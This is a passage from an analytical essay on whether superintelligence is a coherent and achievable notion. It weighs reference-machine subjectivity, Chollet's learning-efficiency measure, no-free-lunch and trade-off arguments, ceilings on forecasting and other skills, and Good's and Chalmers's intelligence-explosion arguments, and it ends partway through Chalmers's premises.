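Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score, which they call "entirely subjective". In one proof, they construct an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

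These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, a condition that any class of natural machines would have to meet.

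Once someone fixes a reference machine, which sets the weight of each task, "more intelligent than" has an exact meaning for any two agents, including a person and a computer. The critics are therefore wrong that a single scale for all minds is incoherent. But their objection about the weights is correct, because there are infinitely many such scales that disagree with one another, and so far no one has found a mathematical reason to prefer one.

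Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other if the list of environments includes every computable one. This is awkward for people who prefer to compare minds ability by ability. If two agents would act differently in some situation, one environment leads both to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the other agent nothing. Another environment does the reverse. For example, a chess grandmaster does not dominate a beginner if the list includes a game that rewards only a blunder the beginner makes and the grandmaster avoids.

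A list limited to human interests would leave out that game, because nobody cares about it. But extending the list to everything, which was meant to make comparison more objective, makes dominance impossible.

### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet makes the choice of tasks part of his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), published two years after his essay against the intelligence explosion, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. In his view, a program that plays chess well shows the intelligence of its programmers and is itself no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof.

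Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks considered, and the value is how much the measurer cares about each one. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of a good solution that the system could not get from its training examples and built-in knowledge. Prior knowledge is the share of that solution the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. If prior knowledge and experience total 0.3 for the first system and 0.6 for the second, the first gets twice the score.

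Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's "single absolute scale". He thinks human intelligence is itself specialized, and gives route planning as an example. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He concludes that any measure needs a scope, that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully approach for now, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

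Every comparison on this measure is therefore relative to a choice of tasks that both systems can learn and a level of skill that both can reach. Chollet also recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, since measuring that knowledge fully would be impractical. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach the chosen level. The result may change with the choice of tasks, just as the Legg-Hutter score may change with the choice of reference machine.

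Superintelligence is still a meaningful concept. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that there was no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and that people might build systems with "intelligence beyond that of humans". His measure also concerns how efficiently a system learns, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns how well it performs. A machine that needed a million times more text than a person to learn law and chemistry might score badly on Chollet's measure and still be better than anyone at both subjects.

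Chollet's measure also depends on the choice of reference machine. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that generalization difficulty is one program length divided by another. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language that makes both programs a million bits longer, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so a task that needed hardly any generalization now appears to need as much as possible. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much to Chollet's approach, because the mathematics serves more as inspiration than as a foundation.

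The tests that grew out of Chollet's paper don't use these program lengths. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how ARC Prize scores machines on unfamiliar games whose rules and goals they have to work out for themselves. The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the machine takes, squared, so a machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent. A level can earn at most 115 percent and a whole game at most 100. The test can therefore show that a machine has caught up with people at learning these games, but it can show little about how far the machine has surpassed them.

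### Putting program length into a test

SuperARC, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, returns to the idea of measuring complexity by program length. It gives a model increasingly complex sequences, usually of zeros and ones, and tests whether the model can find the rule behind each one. The reasoning is that someone who understands a sequence can compress it into a short program. According to Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, language models mostly failed, giving the equivalent of "print the sequence" instead of a rule.

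Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC allows sequences with more than one reasonable continuation. For example, after *a, b, b, c, c* the next letter could be *c*, if each letter appears one more time than the last, or *d*, if every letter after *a* appears twice. His own competing test, a new version of one from 1998, accepts a sequence only if all the simplest rules that fit it give the same next item.

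It also uses a language model as the reference machine, which is unusual. The difficulty of an item depends on how improbable the wording of the rule is under the model, given the part of the sequence already shown, and on how long the model takes to apply the rule. A model trained on human writing would give "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" a relatively high probability, whereas a bare-bones computer would need a program that spelled out the countries. When twelve language models took the test, they did worse on items with higher difficulty ratings (a rank correlation of −0.79), and their scores correlated at 0.76 with Epoch AI's index.

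Hernández-Orallo presents this as a way to settle the choice of reference machine by tying it to human culture. That is sensible for measuring systems that will work with people, but different rules would count as simple under a model trained on other texts. He has replaced an arbitrary reference machine with one that people have a reason to care about, much as Chollet chose to measure intelligence over human tasks.

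## Whether a generalist must lose to specialists

Defining a mind that is better than people at everything doesn't show that such a mind can exist. Some critics think it can't, because whatever makes a mind good at some tasks must make it bad at others. In 2017 François Chollet based this argument on a mathematical theorem, and Kevin Kelly based it on a rule of engineering. The theorem is correct and the rule is mostly sound, but both are compatible with a machine that is better than people at everything people do.

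### The no-free-lunch theorem

In a passage that MIRI quotes in its reply, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists and wrote that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* gives a simple version in which someone has to guess the values of an unknown function with finitely many possible inputs and outputs. The guesser knows nothing about the function, so every possible function is equally likely. Under that assumption, no method of guessing unseen values does better on average than any other.

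The smallest useful example has two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, yes and no. That makes four possible functions.

| Value at A | Value at B | Probability if all are equally likely | Probability if constant functions are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| yes | no | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| no | yes | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| no | no | 0.25 | 0.4 |

If all four functions are equally likely and A turns out to be yes, only the first two remain, and B is yes in one and no in the other. Someone who predicts that B will be the same as A is right half the time, and so is someone who predicts the opposite or tosses a coin. More data wouldn't help. If there were 20 inputs and the first 19 all turned out to be yes, two functions would remain, one with yes for the last input and one with no, and they would still be equally likely.

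With the probabilities in the last column, "predict the same" is right whenever the function is constant, which is 80 percent of the time. "Predict the opposite" is right 20 percent of the time, and the coin is still right half the time. The rules are the same as before, but one is now much better than the others.

So the result depends on giving every function equal weight, which is a strange assumption about the actual world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under this assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nobody could do well on most of the possible problems in the average, either. A formula in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that fewer than one in a thousand strings of zeros and ones have a description at least 11 bits shorter than the string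 itself. Nearly all the rest are noise, and a machine could be no better than people at predicting noise and still be better at everything else.

The theorem also applies to human thought. Averaged over all possible problems, a mathematician does no better than a squirrel. If the theorem ruled out machines that are generally smarter than people, it would also rule out people being generally smarter than squirrels.

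Another version of the theorem, which makes no assumption about probabilities, states that for every learner there is some task that it will probably do badly and that another learner would do perfectly. Like Leike and Hutter's proof about dominance, it rules out a mind that is best at every conceivable task, but superintelligence doesn't require that. As *What are the no free lunch theorems* puts it, a general AI has to do well in only one universe, ours.

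### Learning in a world with patterns

Yudkowsky made this reply to Chollet for MIRI using coin tosses. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting a coin that may be biased, gives the probability that the next toss is heads after *M* heads and *N* tails:

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of one-half. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 2/3. Someone who knew in advance that the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time would predict better at first, but the rule nearly catches up within a couple of hundred tosses. Unlike a fixed guess of 73 percent, the rule can also adapt to a different coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time.

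If the coin is fair, there is no bias to detect, but using Laplace's rule makes predictions only slightly worse. Anyone who only has to call heads or tails does no worse with the rule, because every call is right half the time. A method that relies on patterns does badly only in a world where patterns tend to break. In the example with four functions, if the constant functions had a probability of 0.1 each and the other two 0.4 each, "predict the same" would be right only 20 percent of the time.

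Yudkowsky ranks prediction methods roughly by generality. A fixed guess of 73 percent works for one coin, while Laplace's rule works for coins with any bias. People can also notice when a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run, is the most general. Like AIXI, it weighs all computable patterns by their simplicity.

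Chollet wrote that human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. Yudkowsky answered that the human specialty is much broader. People can work on the Moon, although they didn't evolve there, because learning from past experience works there too.

This order depends on what our universe is like, so the claim is partly empirical. The evidence for it is good. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks' built-in biases suit that structure well.

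In a December 2017 blog post, *Quickies*, Aaronson called the theorem trivial because nothing beats trying every answer on random instances of a problem. He objected even more to Chollet's certainty. Computer scientists have a standard for proving something impossible, and he thought Chollet had fallen far short of it. He found Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is nearly sure of the opposite.

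Some theorems of this kind matter in practice. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* gives the example of the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. But that law applies equally to humans and AIs, and a limit would protect a human advantage only if it restricted AIs more than it restricted people.

### Trade-offs and budgets

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly argues from a maxim, without needing a theorem, that nobody can optimize every dimension of anything "made or born", so there are only trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs passably and none very well, and he expects a mind built to do everything to lose to specialized ones for the same reason.

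The neuroscientist Erik Hoel broadened the maxim into the principle that there are no free lunches, and argued that superintelligence would be one. The blogger Kaura describes his argument and replies to it in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Hoel thinks of mental abilities as linked sliders, where raising one usually lowers others, so better attention might mean worse memory. He also compares a superintelligence to an organism that thrives in every environment, and no such organism has ever existed.

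Such trade-offs hold for a fixed budget. Suppose a mind's score in each ability equals the number of units of some resource, such as brain tissue or computing power, that it devotes to that ability.

| | Total units | Mathematics | Reading pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Machine with the person's budget | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Generalist machine | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Specialist machine | 30 | 30 | 0 |

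All four obey Kelly's maxim, since none can gain in one ability without losing in the other. The specialist beats the generalist at mathematics by 30 to 15, as Kelly expects, and another specialist could beat the generalist at reading pictures. The generalist still beats the person at both. In practice, tripling the resources would rarely triple a score, but here the generalist only has to exceed the person's scores of 6 and 4.

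Kelly compares a generalist with specialists that have similar resources, and he may well be right that the generalist loses. But the definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with people, so a machine could be second-best to some other machine at every task and still qualify.

Kelly could fairly point to his analogy with physical machines, none of which can do everything a human body does. But few customers have wanted one machine that can lift shipping containers and thread needles, while many want one AI model that can write code and draft contracts. Epoch AI suggested that this demand is one reason models' abilities rise together.

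### The limits of evolved brains

Kaura gives several reasons to think that the human budget is small. Brain tissue uses a lot of an animal's energy and produces heat. A baby's head has to fit through a birth canal that can't get much wider in a species that walks upright. Signals would take too long to cross a much larger brain. Packing smaller neurons more tightly would shorten the distances between them, but neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which they would start firing at random.

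A building full of computers has limits, but not the same ones as a human brain. Kaura grants that the brain, which does an enormous number of things in parallel, still had strong advantages over supercomputers even in many fairly simple tasks, and that nobody knows where the limits for machines lie. The difference in limits is enough to answer the claim that the trade-offs in human brains show where machines must stop, but it doesn't show how far machines will get.

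Kaura also argues that evolution selected brains for leaving descendants, often by getting along in a group, so a machine could give up many human skills that have little to do with changing the world. A machine can do without balancing on two legs, but one that gave up understanding people would be another savant system, because understanding people is one of the domains in which a superintelligence should excel.

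A better reply is that machines may be able to change their trade-offs from one task to the next. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person is stuck with their brain's balance between the two. Software could switch parts on and off to suit each task, so the trade-off would last only as long as the task.

Kaura's evidence from people is weaker. Hoel cites savants as evidence of trade-offs between abilities, and Kaura answers that most people's abilities are positively correlated. But correlations across people can't rule out trade-offs within each brain.

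Kaura responds to the comparison with organisms by arguing that human civilization already comes fairly close to a creature that can live anywhere. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, might survive a catastrophe that would kill every human. But people can remove every tardigrade from a square kilometer if they want to, and tardigrades can't do the same to people. A specialist can be unbeatable at its specialty and still lose to a generalist in most other contests.

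### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute over generality resumed in public in December 2025, with better-known participants. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, appeared on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in *EP20* (2025), released on December 15. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people only seem general to themselves. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because human memory is too small to search through many possible moves.

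LeCun had made this point before. In a talk in Paris, which *AMI not AGI?* quotes, he said Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" to AGI because human intelligence is specialized.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that the no-free-lunch theorem means that, in practice, any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that brains, like the large AI models of the time, are approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

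That sense of "general" is too broad to be very useful. A twenty-year-old laptop with the right program and unlimited time and memory would be just as general. Kelly had already objected in 2017, in an essay published on The Technium, that no real computer has infinite memory or time, and that in practice speed can be a matter of life and death.

Hassabis's better argument in the same exchange was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, even if chess may also show how limited people are. It is hard to see how a mind specialized in survival could do all that unless its specialty was extremely broad, in which case the two men disagree mostly about terminology.

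Hassabis and LeCun disagree much less about what machines can become. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out such a system, since the brain already has those capabilities. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun used the theorem to argue that a completely general intelligence can never exist, but he also said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as people "in all domains". He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it assumes nothing about how general people are. His chess example supports the same conclusion, since machines can easily beat people at tasks people are bad at.

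### Specialists and generalists in practice

LeCun and three coauthors made the case for specialization at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, then argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it at those. They also point out that planning across arbitrary environments becomes intractable in the worst case.

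Both points are valid objections to a scope of "literally anything computable". But the list of things people do is long but finite, and real planning problems are seldom the worst case. Arbital notes that many formally very hard problems have regularities in practice that make them easier, or have good approximate solutions.

The energy argument also counts each task's requirements separately. Suppose ten tasks each require 8 units of common knowledge, such as how to read, and 2 units of their own. Ten specialists would need 100 units in total, but one generalist could learn the common part once and do all ten with 28. If the tasks had nothing in common, the generalist would save nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure. When they don't, the tasks may compete for space in the network or require conflicting changes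 to its settings, and performance gets worse, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

The results so far roughly fit this account. Language tasks have a lot in common, which may help explain why general language models overtook specialized programs. Predicting protein shapes has little in common with reading or conversation, and specialized models are ahead at it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold as an example, and LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he added that researchers hope to make more generic ones.

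Chess is the clearest win for specialists, since LeCun can point to a $30 gadget that beats nearly anyone. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis said that AI had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the chatbots of the time still couldn't play a decent game of chess. That is a worse result for generalists than the one with proteins, because plenty of people play decent chess, while nobody can do what AlphaFold does. Still, a lack of resources would be an odd explanation for the failure when a cheap gadget has enough of them. Little in the trade-off argument suggests that a large model couldn't learn chess or run a chess program.

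A generalist can also contain specialists. Some large models use only a subset of their parameters for each query, depending on the task, and Goldfeder and colleagues count this as an admission that specialization wins. They expect that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will match the best protein specialist only if it specializes internally. They may be right, but a user who gets both jobs done well has little reason to care whether the system is a single mind or a collection of specialists. The argument is more useful for deciding how to build a capable system than for showing what such a system can't do.

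Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define it as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They leave open what counts as useful. They measure this intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks, which is similar to Chollet's 2019 measure of learning efficiency.

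The paper argues against generality, but the machine it describes is still very general. It differs from Bostrom's superintelligence mainly because it only has to be able to learn each task and doesn't have to be good at all of them at once. If learning chemistry made such a system worse at law, it might never lead in both. But developers can copy software, so they could train one copy in chemistry and another in law, and have each consult the other. Each copy would be a specialist, and together they would surpass people in both fields.

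## Whether abilities have ceilings near the human level

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed human performance, so nothing could meet it if people already perform close to the best possible level in most domains. Appealing to dominance doesn't answer this objection, because a machine that was only slightly better than people at everything would still dominate them.

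### Finite does not mean nearby

In his Technium essay, Kevin Kelly points out that temperature, space, time and speed all have limits, as far as science knows. He infers that reason has a limit too, and asks why people couldn't already be at or just below it.

Intelligence plausibly has limits. Genewein and colleagues list several that would apply to any machine, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information and the time that real-world experiments take. They add that one can rarely tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing aging, is possible. A finite limit can also be far above human ability. The speed of light, for example, is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. People cannot be at the limit in arithmetic or memory, because machines are already ahead in both, as Kelly himself grants.

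François Chollet makes a more specific version of the argument in the March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes. If intelligence is a conversion ratio, as in his 2019 measure of how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, it has a best possible value. Increasing it is then like making a ball rounder, which has a limit, rather than making a tower taller, which doesn't. Once the ball is nearly spherical, more polishing hardly changes it. Chollet thinks smart individuals are not quite at the optimum but are close enough that further improvement would be marginal.

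Genewein and colleagues explain that Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method, makes the fewest errors on average across all computable environments. There is therefore a limit to how much any mind can learn from given data, but this doesn't show how close people are to it. If people extract 90 percent of what their data could teach them, a perfect learner would learn only 11 percent more, but if they extract 1 percent, it would learn a hundred times as much. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, mentions in Chollet's favor that people score about 85 percent on his abstract puzzles. But Chollet designed those puzzles around human abilities, so a high human score is weak evidence that people are near the limit.

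### Errors that nobody can avoid

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a better reason to expect low ceilings in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that even a perfect mind would make because the outcome is partly random. They think people are already near this limit in many areas, including some that feature prominently in hopes and fears about AI.

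Suppose that people get 22 percent of answers wrong on each of two tasks.

| | Human error | Irreducible error | Share of human errors that a perfect machine could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with a low ceiling | 22% | 20% | 9% |
| Task with a high ceiling | 22% | 1% | 95% |

The human score is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much room is left. That depends on the task.

Chess has exact rules and no hidden information, so its irreducible error is zero. Players make mistakes only because they can't calculate far enough. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses handicaps to estimate how far top players are from perfect play. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have restored the human lead. The best programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, so the best people must be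 at least that far from perfect play.

Chaotic systems are different because small errors in measurement grow quickly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Better reasoning can't replace details that nobody measured. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that politics is even harder to predict, because governments react to one another's moves, whereas people's responses to a forecast don't change the weather.

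Judgments can also have a ceiling because the data behind them is thin. If two illnesses cause identical symptoms, and 60 percent of patients with those symptoms have the milder one, any doctor who sees only the symptoms will be wrong at least 40 percent of the time. Noah Smith suspects that many everyday judgments are similar. He writes in Noahpinion that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to get lunch.

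But a blood test might tell the two illnesses apart and reduce the error to almost nothing. Whether an error is irreducible depends on what information someone has. A machine that can gather more information than a person, or read more of what already exists, can have a higher ceiling on the same question.

### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They also admitted that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (stating probabilities that don't match how often things happen). That makes the forecasting prediction harder to refute, since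 calibration is a large part of forecasting skill.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run the most useful series of tests. Its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots answer the same questions on politics, economics, technology and other subjects. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores so far. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

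| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a 49 percent probability when the professionals gave it 60 percent. A score of −0.26 means that the bots gave it 59.8 percent. The gap in the latest tournament was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals in the spring tournament could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

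ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. This evidence is weaker, partly because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and it matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

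Some of the agreement may also come from copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. Two forecasters who both stay close to the market will look equally good, whatever their own ability.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Calling the forecasting prediction falsified is premature, because no test has shown AI clearly ahead of a team of trained people. But the results don't confirm a ceiling either. Bots are now about level with people, which would be true whether they were leveling off or on their way past the human level. Their score rose by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026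 and by only one point after that, but one small change isn't enough to show a plateau.

### How much room forecasting has

Daniel Reeves expects AI forecasters to end up only slightly ahead of human ones. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most prediction to forecasting next month's weather. He bases this partly on a 2010 study he coauthored, which found that prediction markets barely beat very simple statistical models at predicting football games, baseball games and box-office revenue. He limits his forecast to the next couple of years and says an actual superintelligence might do better.

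Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that sport is an unusual case, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. Compared with answering 50 percent every time, the markets in the sports study reduced this error by 0.04, while Metaculus's professionals, on mostly geopolitical questions, reduced it by 0.13. Alexander also notes that Samotsvety, a team of especially skilled forecasters, does better than ordinary professionals, so those professionals can't have been at the limit.

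He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70 percent, but his estimates of the gain are modest. He calculates that if a market gives an event a 50 percent chance and the event then happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 percent. The range comes from rough analogies, including one with chess, so it is little more than an informed guess.

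Even a small advantage can decide a contest made up of many separate decisions. In the low-ceiling task above, a perfect machine is right 80 percent of the time and a person 78 percent. If their errors are independent, the machine has about a 60 percent chance of being ahead after 100 questions, 86 percent after 1,000 and more than 99.9 percent after 10,000. Casinos profit from roulette this way, although nobody can predict where the ball will land. An advantage of this size would matter a great deal in financial trading but much less in a single war.

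### Advantages besides better reasoning

Chollet grants that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he treats these as separate from intelligence, and argues that people can get most of them from external tools. Genewein and colleagues identify six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. The table pairs each with its closest human substitute.

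| Advantage of digital minds | Closest substitute for people |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Search and summaries, though someone still has to read them |
| Faster thinking | Calculators and simulations, for steps that people can specify |
| Larger working memory | Notes and databases |
| Moving to better hardware | None |
| Exact copying, memories included | Teaching, which takes years and loses detail |
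| Direct sharing of what each copy learns | Conversation and written records |

Tools replace some of these abilities much better than others. A phone gives anyone perfect recall of a million telephone numbers, but no tool lets a surgeon make a thousand copies of herself. Towell adds that notes solve only the storage problem. Someone can write down 500 variables but can still think about only a few at a time, and may never notice a pattern that involves all of them.

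None of the six requires better reasoning at each step. If a machine reasoned only as well as a good engineer, ten times the computing power could still run ten times as many copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. This is a good reply for work that people can divide up or speed up. It helps less where the ceiling comes from missing data, because a million copies given the same symptoms would make the same wrong diagnosis.

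But speed can also bring in more data. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, once doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks that human forecasters often rely on judgment because full research would take too long. He describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

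Smith accepts that human reasoning may already be near the point of diminishing returns. In Noahpinion, he argues that machines could still transform the economy by doing things that people do badly or can't do at all. One is copying, since a company can build more data centers but can't quickly produce more adults. Another is collecting know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. Smith says that no one at Zeiss could fully explain how, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across its employees. An AI with enough sensors in a factory might learn such tricks, or find new ones, by comparing more detail than any manager could follow.

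His most speculative suggestion is that nature has "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but that a machine can use. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it without much success, and then language models learned to write fluently. Towell makes a similar argument about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because those shapes depend on interactions among thousands of parts. If many other subjects are like this, groups of people with ordinary tools won't be able to keep up with machines, and Chollet's point about tools won't hold in the cases that matter most.

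Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. But if every AI counts as a human tool, no AI could surpass people, however capable it became, and the claim would no longer be about the limits of any ability. A more informative test is whether the person still contributes anything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves.

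They consider chess an exception because few tasks depend so much on rapid calculation. Reeves, in AGI Friday, thinks the exception is forecasting. He agrees with them that it has a low ceiling, but expects AI to become far better than people at most other things, with chess, mathematics and programming as the early cases. A recent result in mathematics supports him. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and it is hard to believe that mathematicians had failed to solve it because they were already near the limit of performance.

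## Whether an intelligence explosion needs a single scale

Critics also doubt that an intelligence explosion could make machines far surpass people. They reason that only a quantity can grow explosively, and that intelligence isn't a quantity if it has many dimensions. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a mild form of this argument in 2016. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes it as the objection that intelligence is predicted to grow faster and faster, but it isn't clear how to measure it. The classic argument for an explosion does depend on ranking machines by intelligence, but David Chalmers later found a version that doesn't. His version still needs a scale for at least one ability.

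### Good's argument in steps

I. J. Good made the argument in a few sentences in 1965. With the reasoning that Chalmers adds, it has six steps:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design.
4. People designed the first machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
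5. The new machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
6. Machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 compare machines with people one activity at a time, so they don't require a single scale. But the word "better" in steps 3 and 4 poses a problem. Suppose people can design machines that score (9, 3) or (5, 6) in mathematics and reading pictures, with every score far above the human level, and they build the (5, 6) machine. It might surpass people as a designer because it can build a (12, 2) machine, which no person can, and still be unable to design a machine that improves on its own scores of (5, 6). On a single scale this couldn't happen, because anything better than the best machine people can design would also be better than the one they built.

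Step 5 works only if each new machine is better than the last at designing machines. If a successor improved only at mathematics and reading pictures, the chain would end there.

Step 6 also depends on how large the gains are. If one generation improves by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent and so on, every machine beats its predecessor, but none gets more than about 21 percent ahead of the starting point. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection, and Chalmers answered in his 2012 reply to commentators that his version of the argument requires every generation to beat the last by at least a fixed amount. That excludes shrinking gains by definition, but it doesn't show that real machines would keep making gains of that size. For this, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings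 a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

To avoid assuming that all minds fit on one scale, Chalmers replaces intelligence with particular abilities that one can compare between systems. His argument has two premises:

- Some ability *G* is self-amplifying. People can create systems with more of it than they have themselves, and any increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the *G* of the best system that its possessor can create.
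- Some other ability *H*, which people care about, follows *G* at least loosely, so that a large enough increase in *G* always produces an increase in *H*.

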